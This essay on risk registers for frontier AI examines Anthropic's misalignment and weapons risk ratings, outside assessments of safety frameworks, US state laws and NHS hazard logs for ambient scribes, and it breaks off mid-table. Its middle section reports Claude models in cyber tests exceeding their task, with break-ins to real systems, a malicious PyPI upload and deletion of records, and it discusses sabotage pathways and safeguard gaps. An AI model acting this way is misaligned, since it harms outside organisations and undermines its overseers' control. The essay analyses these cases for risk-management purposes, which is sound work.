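Layered safeguards are reassuring because an attacker has to get past all of them, but how much they reassure depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has three layers and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get past all three, but if they all miss the same attempts, 10% do.

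| Situation | Share of attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| The three layers fail independently | 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% |
| Half of each layer's misses come from one shared weakness | About 5% |
| One method defeats all three layers | Up to 10% |
| The layers fail independently, but 1% of attempts skip all three | About 1.1% |

Out of 1,000 attempts, 1 gets through in the best case and 100 in the worst. No more than 100 can get through because each layer alone stops 90%. In each of the first three rows, a company that tests the layers separately would find that each layer misses 10%. To tell these cases apart, it has to send the same attacks through all the layers together.

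In the last row, adding a fourth layer of the same quality would only cut the share of attempts that get through from 1.1% to 1.01%, because nearly all the successful attempts skip every layer. Finding the traffic that skips the safeguards would be far more useful.

Anthropic had planned four layers of protection to back up the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and they failed together. Access control depended on vendors with weak screening. One setting disabled both real-time blocking and the recording of flags, so later reviewers had nothing to review. The rapid-response team can patch only problems that somebody detects. The model's refusal training presumably still worked.

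### Which test supports which claim

The weapons entries are really bundles of claims, and each piece of evidence supports only one or two of them:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model may help people with basic training | Biology and chemistry evaluations | Few: Anthropic already assumes this is true |
| The model can't replace scarce experts | Uplift trials, comparisons with experts | Relies heavily on judgment |
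| The classifiers block dangerous requests | Red teaming, bug bounties | Testers may miss what an attacker finds |
| No effective universal jailbreak is widely available | Searches and threat intelligence | A group can keep a jailbreak private |
| Exempt users are trustworthy | Manual vetting | Vendors' workers got an exemption without Anthropic's vetting |
| All other traffic passes through the classifiers | No test in the February summary | False for eleven months |
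| Nobody will steal the model | Security controls | The strongest state attackers are out of scope |

The claim that failed was about coverage. Red teaming would not have revealed the failure, because a bug bounty measures how well the classifiers resist attack where they are running. Anthropic could have checked coverage with little effort by sending a harmless test phrase through every route to a model and seeing whether the classifiers reacted. The share of traffic that the classifiers cover would make a good key control indicator in SaferAI's register.

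Mowshowitz notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A month without bug bounty findings is therefore weak evidence that no jailbreak exists.

The claim about expert substitution is becoming harder to support. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released after the August report, Anthropic holds its judgment on novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and keeps the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5. As with Opus 4 in 2025, the company is relying on safeguards because its evaluation can't settle the question. It would make sense for the entry to start relying on safeguards too, before the capability argument fails.

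Anthropic has also begun to report evidence from real use. In September 2026, it announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), from the same month, Anthropic assesses misuse by how much AI adds to an attacker's speed, scale and depth. Trained scientists don't fit neatly into either weapons entry, because they know far more than the novices in the first and may lack the money and team assumed in the second.

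## Anthropic's record of misalignment risk

Anthropic's Risk Reports also have an entry for the danger that a misaligned Claude model, one that acts against its developer's or users' intentions, contributes to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low". This entry is harder to write than the ones for weapons. Analysts know roughly which steps in making a biological weapon are difficult because states have built them, but no misaligned model has caused a catastrophe, so Anthropic has to reason from smaller kinds of misbehaviour.

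### Why there is no accident rate

By autumn 2026, Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six (about 1 in 23,500) in which a model had broken into outside systems.

In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is about 5,000 times the earlier figure. In Anthropic's simulation of its own worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

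These figures count slightly different things, but much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. The British testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic designed its simulation to bring out the behaviour, so each figure depends on the test as much as on the model. None of the figures is a rate of catastrophe, because nobody knows how many break-ins by a model would lead to one, or whether the two are connected at all.

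### What the entry covers

Anthropic's record of misalignment risk began as a practice exercise. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 and called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Bowman (2025) said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Anthropic later promised a similar report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and didn't want to rely only on subjective judgment.

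The February 2026 Risk Report called the risk "sabotage", meaning that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic listed eight pathways for this. Six start inside Anthropic, such as poisoning the training data of future models or doing deliberately poor safety research. The other two involve sabotage inside a rival AI developer or a major government.

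The August report kept eight pathways but renamed the risk "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and defined misalignment more narrowly. Mowshowitz quotes the definition, under which a particular computation inside the model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

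That definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, whereas the February scenario included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. August's "low" rating therefore covers a somewhat narrower risk than February's "very low", so the increase for the same set of risks is at least as large as the change in wording suggests.

Mowshowitz objects to the exclusion because much of the harm in the events leading up to OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in was incidental rather than intended. A hazard log could accommodate both views by adding a second entry for incidental harm.

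### The argument behind the rating

In February, Anthropic based its assessment of misalignment risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on four claims. It said that earlier models and this model's training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that Anthropic's tests found none, that the model couldn't have undermined those tests, and that the model had limited ability to carry out long or hidden plans.

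The August argument has eight claims and covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic now distinguishes misalignment it has reason to believe exists from misalignment it might have missed. It also distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances.

| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's position in August |
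|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low; catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist; catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low; catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |

For each row, the risk is the probability that the misalignment occurs, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The first row covers known misalignment, which definitely occurs, so its assessment depends on the harm being small or preventable. The second row's assessment depends almost entirely on the probability, because Anthropic is much less sure that it could prevent the harm. New evidence can therefore undermine the assessment in one row without affecting another.

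The evidence includes experience with earlier Claude models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, and its pre-release alignment assessments. The argument also depends on the assumptions that new models resemble their predecessors, that Anthropic's eight pathways cover the important dangers, and that its models are unlikely to be able to secretly undermine its checks. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the last assumption were wrong.

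Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims but not that the eight pathways are sufficient. If a developer lists eight dangers and prepares only for those, its success with them is little evidence that it could handle a ninth. The objection is fair, and adding more pathways wouldn't fully answer it. A better test would be to ask outsiders for pathways Anthropic hadn't considered and see whether its existing safeguards cover them.

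### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic is fairly specific about severity. In February it prioritized versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, such as from a hypothetical 2% to 3%.

Anthropic describes likelihood using two situations instead of a percentage. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, Anthropic would consider the harm "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider the harm "highly plausible". Actual use in February was between the two, since Opus 4.6 worked at Anthropic both with and without human operators. The two situations show what the rating depends on, but not where "very low" ends and "low" begins.

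The record since 2025 shows how much the words can hide:

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, corrected to "very low" |
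| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In April, the risk rose but the rating stayed at "very low", so the increase shows only in the added phrase. The June entry of "low" was an error in the executive summary of the system card, which Anthropic corrected on 25 June to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's August report did raise the rating to "low". A reader who had seen only the uncorrected card and the August report would have concluded that the rating had not changed.

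Mowshowitz reports that the risk from the pathways Anthropic covers comes out as "very low" if the company's claims are right, and that it chose "low" in August because it had become less certain. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the same reason, citing "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". So the company became less confident in its main argument but didn't conclude that the argument had failed. It had to use one word to express both the size of the risk and its confidence in the argument.

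Mowshowitz also points out that one of the eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than the risk from one source, so the overall rating couldn't have been "very low" anyway, which would have been obvious if the ratings were numbers.

### What the test incidents show

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, and on 9 September it added a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside partner had built. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

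- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
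- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of the simulation. It revised this view by September. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and made the surroundings look more real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models showed two forms of misalignment. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing ("biased reasoning"), and they continued even when this could do harm ("recklessness"). Anthropic also regretted having relied on Claude's stated beliefs.

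Anthropic had seen milder versions of both before, so the incidents belong in the "known" row of the August argument. They weaken the claim that known misalignment does little harm, and Anthropic says they changed its view of how severe the consequences can be. They also weaken the evidence for the other rows, because Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this serious. None of those tests had combined a task that had no legitimate solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

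There are good reasons not to rate the risk much higher than "low". In every case, a single model was trying to complete its assigned task. Anthropic found no sign of other goals, coordination between models or attempts at concealment. It also found that the safeguards on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Breaking into a company's database is serious, but it is very different from sabotaging safety research.

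Still, the entry depends heavily on Anthropic noticing when something goes wrong, and Mowshowitz asks how confident it can be about that. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find out until August, so it published its February rating, which focused on Opus 4.6, without knowing about the break-in. Anthropic corrected the February rating for existing weapons after discovering that contractors had been using its models without biological classifiers. The January break-in seems a comparable reason to revisit the February rating of "very low" for misalignment.

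Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was collecting transcripts for METR and noticed that its first search had missed some. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, US lawmakers asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An entry should state how widely the developer searched as well as what it found, because a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did.

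The record also lacks a cause for the biased reasoning, because Anthropic searched its training data and found no definitive source. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, down from 80%. Without a known cause, it's hard to tell whether Anthropic has fixed the problem or only reduced it in situations like the ones it tested.

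### Coverage dates and later findings

Anthropic published the August report on 14 August, but it describes the situation on 15 July, as The Next Web notes. The first three incidents became public between those dates, as did the one in the British tests, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Taken literally, the coverage date puts the rating before the disclosures that changed it. Anthropic was right to take the disclosures into account anyway, because otherwise it would have published a rating it no longer believed. But the rating is based on early information. In mid-August the company had published only its milder explanation of the first three incidents, hadn't reported the fourth, and hadn't assessed the transcripts from the British tests. It published that assessment on 23 October.

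The British case matters because the operational explanation doesn't work as well there, since nobody had left the connection open by accident. But both cases involved models without their usual cyber safeguards, so neither shows how often a public model would behave this way.

The system card for the 5.1 models kept the rating at "low". That rating may well be right, since "low" already allowed for uncertainty and some of the later findings could fall within that allowance. A hazard log would make the rating easier to follow. Each new finding would link to the risk's entry, and the risk owner would record whether it changed the rating, even when it did not.

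### A model that nobody outside can use

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 is slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

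Six of the eight misalignment pathways start inside Anthropic, so release makes less difference than it would in a conventional product log, which might treat an unreleased product as harmless to customers. For example, a model that writes training data for its successors could already poison that data before release. Keeping the model inside the company protects rival developers and governments from direct exposure, but does not address the six internal pathways.

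The entry is also harder for outsiders to assess because Model 2 isn't public. They can't run their own tests on it, so they depend on what Anthropic reports.

### Should the rating be a number?

The main objection to verbal ratings is that nobody can check them. If a reviewer takes "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and Anthropic takes it to mean 1 in 50, the two can agree on the rating while disagreeing twentyfold about the risk. METR has reviewed this part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal version of the document. Reviewers working this way can't check the evidence itself. They can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence the document describes, but a vague conclusion makes that harder.

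The argument against giving a number is that it would be falsely precise. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst puts the chance that a severe form of misalignment exists at 0.1% to 5%, the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened at 1% to 20%, and the chance that safeguards fail to prevent it at 20% to 80%. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 500,000, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 125. An estimate of 0.01% would fall near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but it would look like a measurement when it was mostly guesswork. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic's own formula is true by definition but of little use if nobody can measure its terms.

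This is a good argument against a single figure, but not against a range. "Low" involves the same uncertainty but doesn't show how wide it is. Anthropic published a range for novel weapons in the same report, even though several of the inputs to that range were also guesses, and its policy page says Risk Reports "quantify risk".

A range wouldn't make the rating easy to test, though. If the true risk were 1% a year, a decade without a catastrophe would be likely whether the estimate was right or ten times too high. Estimates for events that happen often enough to check would be more useful. In February, for example, Anthropic could have estimated the chance of discovering by the end of August that a Claude model had broken into an outside system. Readers could now compare that forecast with what happened to judge how well the company understands its models.

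### Writing down what nobody knows

Anthropic lists several limitations of its August argument, including that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This limitation would be more useful if restated as an observable condition, such as "a new model does much better on the research test than its developers predicted". Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview already had a section on observations that could change its assessment.

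An entry that kept these things apart might look like this at the end of October 2026. The last two rows are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Known | Seven of Anthropic's test runs and nine British ones affected real people or organisations. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in its own cases |
| Assumed | The eight pathways cover the main dangers. New models resemble earlier ones. Serious misbehaviour would leave signs |
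| Rating | Very low if the assumptions hold; "low" after allowing for doubt about them |
| Confidence | Moderate for known misalignment, lower for context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found |
| Would raise the rating | A similar incident in ordinary use with safeguards on. A model that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Another old incident in the logs |
| Would lower the rating | Pre-release tests correctly predict how several new models behave in use. Staff quickly find incidents that colleagues have planted in the logs |

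The last row is the hardest to fill in, because a year with no recorded incidents is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed one. Planting incidents would help measure how likely staff are to notice. If they found 19 out of 20, a year in which they found no real incidents would be some evidence that none had occurred, at least none resembling the planted ones.

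## What outside assessments found in developers' frameworks

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most developers do. Several outside groups have compared companies' published safety frameworks to find out what is typical. These comparisons can show whether a company has promised to name risk owners or track risks over time, both of which a risk register requires, but they provide much less evidence of whether the company keeps those promises.

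### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first released in December 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks and had done so. Six others, including Mistral AI, had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

The researchers took their 65 criteria from the risk management framework SaferAI had proposed that February. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

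The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. The researchers suggest that AI companies could adopt good governance practices that already exist in banking and nuclear power, whereas some methods of analysing frontier risks may not exist yet.

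The totals depend heavily on SaferAI's own idea of good practice. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Some of the documents are now out of date, such as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had no Risk Reports.

### The criteria closest to a register

None of the 65 criteria explicitly requires a risk register, but several cover parts of one. The medians below are calculated from the study's score tables.

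| What the framework should contain | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk scenarios | 17.5% | Meta and xAI, 50% |
| Priority for the most severe and probable risks | 17.5% | Cohere, 75% |
| A process for finding unknown risks before release | 0% | Amazon, 10% |
| A defined owner for each key risk | 10% | Microsoft, 75% |
| A system for tracking risks | 25% | OpenAI and NVIDIA, 75% |
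| An executive risk officer | 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | 0% | Microsoft, 50% |

Microsoft scored highest on risk ownership because it gives designated senior executives authority over risks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether that person owns risks or checks the people who do. Eight companies scored 0% on having an executive risk officer. Seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit.

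No company published probability and severity scores for its risk scenarios. Cohere came closest, rating different harms from "low" to "very high", although its framework received the lowest total score in the assessment.

Neither of the two high scores for tracking was given for a complete risk register for frontier models. OpenAI scored 75% for investing in tests that indicate when a model has reached a threshold. The test results would fill the evidence field of a register entry, but not the owner or status fields. NVIDIA received the same score for its repository of hazards, but it uses a different list for frontier models.

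The total scores are also a poor guide to which companies keep a register. Tracking makes up less than 1% of the total and risk ownership about 1.6%, so raising both from zero to a perfect score would add only about 2.4 percentage points.

### Changes without a reason

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version in August. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three governance bodies with "appropriate governance function". It also removed from its AI research threshold the example of a model that doubled the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024.

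Neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened its commitments. Either may have had good reasons, since a threshold can be badly chosen and a company can simplify a public document without weakening its internal rules. A hazard log would have required someone to explain why a company removed a limit the month after a model exceeded it. The EU Code now requires a changelog for this purpose, and Anthropic gave lengthy reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

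### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from benchmark results to protection for whistleblowers. It used public material up to 3 June 2026 and invited the companies to add to it through a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators.

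Anthropic came first with an average of 2.66, on a scale where A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI followed with 2.28, and Mistral was last with 0.33.

The "risk assessment" grades are the most relevant to a register because they concern tests that companies have actually run on their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, and the others a D- or an F. The experts identified three gaps that affected even the leaders:

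- No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review.
- Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers also pay their outside testers.
- Companies disclosed little about testing before internal use. OpenAI was the only one to explain how the two relate, and it said outside testing finished after "some period of broad internal use".

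The third gap matters for any entry on misalignment, since most of the pathways in Anthropic's own record start inside the company.

One expert complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose risks. The second criticism is not entirely true of OpenAI, which publishes its five criteria for choosing risks. But SaferAI found that OpenAI doesn't explain why the categories it leaves out don't meet those criteria.

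Some things had improved since the previous edition, in winter 2025. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after running more evaluations and describing its threat modelling in more detail. Five companies had published and updated fuller frameworks, and Google DeepMind had added manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

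The Index isn't a fully independent check on SaferAI's results, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, although the experts chose the grades themselves. They gave a later version of Anthropic's framework a B-, but that grade and SaferAI's 34% are on scales that aren't comparable.

 

The companies' rankings and the individual findings are more informative than the total scores, but even the rankings depend on what the graders count. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit promises, while Google DeepMind ranked well ahead in the Index. Two of the Index's indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company could keep excellent risk records and still do badly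 on both.

### Frameworks and international standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards such as ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general. It does not score the frameworks. The team was led from Oxford and included SaferAI staff.

Developers' frameworks include capability thresholds, triggers for evaluations and, in some cases, stress tests by third parties. The standards rarely include these. They also predate general-purpose AI, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. But the standards require an organisation to justify its criteria for acceptable risk and to connect its test results to severity and likelihood, steps that developers often leave implicit.

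Without that connection, a developer can't compare its own entries. If a model crosses one threshold for cyberattacks and another for biology, the framework may prescribe safeguards for each, but the developer still doesn't know which risk is larger or which one the next engineer should work on. Ziosi and colleagues recommend making thresholds comparable across risks, recording how each decision dealt with uncertainty, and assessing the residual risk after mitigation. A risk owner can do little without staff or a budget, and they also note that most frameworks describe resources vaguely or not at all.

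### Risks that nobody has listed

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the sharpest criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written in 2025 for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose contributors speak only for themselves. They review five frameworks but concentrate on those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they consider the strongest.

They argue that developers mostly prepare for dangers that someone has already described. A developer lists worrying scenarios, picks warning signs and tests for them. This fails if nobody thought of the scenario, if the test misses the ability, or if the safeguard doesn't work. A sound process would estimate the chance of each failure and the total risk that remains, and stop the work if that risk outweighed the benefits. None of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or described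 a process for estimating its probability.

The critics also object to wording that treats a test result as a fact about the model. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models "reaching" a critical level, but the critics would write "assessed as reaching". In a log, "Testers could not get the model to write a working exploit in 20 days" is more useful than "The model cannot write exploits" because a reader can see what might overturn the finding.

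Anthropic's policy at the time left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand the risk well enough. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's call for a compelling case that no unevaluated scenario carried substantial risk. Cohere similarly said it excluded autonomous AI because research on the subject was immature.

Part of the criticism is now dated, because OpenAI has replaced the 2023 framework that the critics reviewed and Anthropic published a range of probabilities for novel weapons in August 2026. Collman and colleagues also predict, but do not show, that honest estimates would reveal the risk to be unacceptable. Their complaint about residual risk doesn't depend on that prediction, and it matches SaferAI's results, in which every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

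The critics describe how petroleum companies separate "known" risks, which they have formally documented, from "unknown" ones, and use investigations to move risks from the second group to the first. A number for an AI developer's unknown risks would be mostly guesswork, but the developer could at least measure what share of its incidents match no existing entry in its register. If 5 of its last 20 incidents matched none (an invented figure), it would have good reason to doubt that the register was nearly complete.

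### What a published document can't reveal

A framework can be better or worse than the company's practice, because a developer may publish little about strong internal controls or make promises it doesn't keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI's criteria also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company can score well for having a threshold that is far too high.

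SaferAI gave Anthropic 41% for risk treatment, the highest score of the twelve developers, during the eleven months when the biological classifiers were blocking nothing on the contractors' platforms, a gap nobody could have found by reading the policy.

Outsiders need access to a company to check its practice. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. All twelve companies had scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic has since partly addressed this. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports.

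### What California and New York require

Two state laws make parts of this voluntary system mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The deadlines below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

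| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Must publish | Safety framework | Safety framework |
| Must report | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Neither law requires a risk register. A framework describes how a company intends to manage risks, and an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, but neither document shows which risks are open today. New York has opened a system for registering developers, not their risks. Still, a company with 72 hours to report an incident would have a practical reason to keep its records in order.

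SB 53 could discourage companies from promising to keep a register, because a developer can be fined for violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. SaferAI would give a higher score to a company that promised to review every entry monthly than to one that wrote "we may review risks as appropriate," but the first company would take a legal risk whenever it missed a month, while the second would take very little.

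Audits might give developers more reason to keep a risk register. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). To check whether a company followed its framework, an auditor will need dated records of particular risks and decisions, which a company without a register would have to piece together afterwards.

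## A language model in a clinical product: who owns each hazard

England's national standards call for two hazard logs for patient-care software, one kept by the company that makes it and one by the hospital that uses it. Both logs are harder to keep when the software runs on another company's language model, because the model's provider can cause a hazard without contributing to either log.

An ambient scribe, for example, records a consultation, turns the speech into text and uses a language model to draft the medical note, which the clinician checks and signs. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) directs health organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". It cites a study in which clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and appointments were 8.2% shorter.

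Four parties affect what ends up in the note: the model's provider, the company that makes the scribe, the hospital and the clinician. In the EU's terms, the scribe's maker is a downstream provider and the hospital is a deployer.

### Two standards and two logs

The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. Each party manages its own clinical risks, appoints a clinical safety officer, and keeps a hazard log and a safety case. The manufacturer's log covers what could go wrong with the product as designed, such as confusing two similar drug names. A hospital's log covers hazards in its own setting, such as noise from building work that drowns out the patient's voice in a clinic.

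The maker's safety case report links the two logs, and the hospital has a right to request it. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, this report lists the risks, the controls built into the product and any "transferred" controls, which the hospital has to carry out. For a scribe, the obvious transferred control is that a clinician reads every draft. NIST also wants organisations to document residual risk for those downstream, but a transferred control specifies what the hospital has to do about that risk.

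Transferring a risk can fail if the recipient treats the accompanying guidance as optional. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* from PRSB, the body that sets standards for British care records, covers a referral standard rather than an AI product. It describes some residual risk as transferred "with guidance" to the implementers, and stresses that this guidance must become a requirement when they build their systems.

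Inside the hospital, the log feeds into a wider risk register. At RDaSH, an NHS trust based in Doncaster, every safety case with an active hazard log goes into the trust's register, and whoever authorises a new system accepts its residual clinical risk on the trust's behalf. But a company that sells a general-purpose model isn't normally making a health IT system, so neither standard requires it to keep a hazard log.

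The versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 in force date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than having to comply. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow binding standards that also cover IT suppliers, but only future versions are likely to use those powers. In 11 focus groups in 2025, makers, hospitals and safety officers all wanted to keep the standards mandatory, and every group named AI governance as a gap. They also considered the existing means of enforcement too weak. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England plans to publish a response with its proposed changes.

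### Guidance for scribes

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, revised in January 2026, tells hospitals to complete the DCB0160 documents and check that the supplier has completed its own. It lists missing information, incorrect information and delayed output as clinical hazards. It also warns that a scribe might record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis or perform poorly with some accents, and that clinicians might trust it too much. Users must approve each output before anyone acts on it, and the hospital should collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

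The guidance and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, appear to disagree about whether a scribe is a medical device. NHS England considers a scribe that summarises with generative AI probably to be one, and its supplier registry requires at least the lowest class of registration. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* (2026) quotes later MHRA guidance that products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for a clinician to review" are not devices under current rules. The DCB standards apply either way. The clinician's review is the main safety control and, under the MHRA guidance, also part of the reason the product is not regulated as a device.

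The registry gives hospitals limited assurance because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Even a completeness check would have helped in Ontario, where the province approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 11 of the vendors had not submitted the required third-party reports or security certification, and five had not submitted the required threat or privacy assessments.

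### How often the drafts are wrong

NHS England first promised template hazard logs for scribes in early 2026. By May it was promising examples sometime in 2026 or 2027. Until those appear, error studies are a better source for a hospital filling in the probability field.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts:

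| Finding | Share of assessed drafts |
|---|---|
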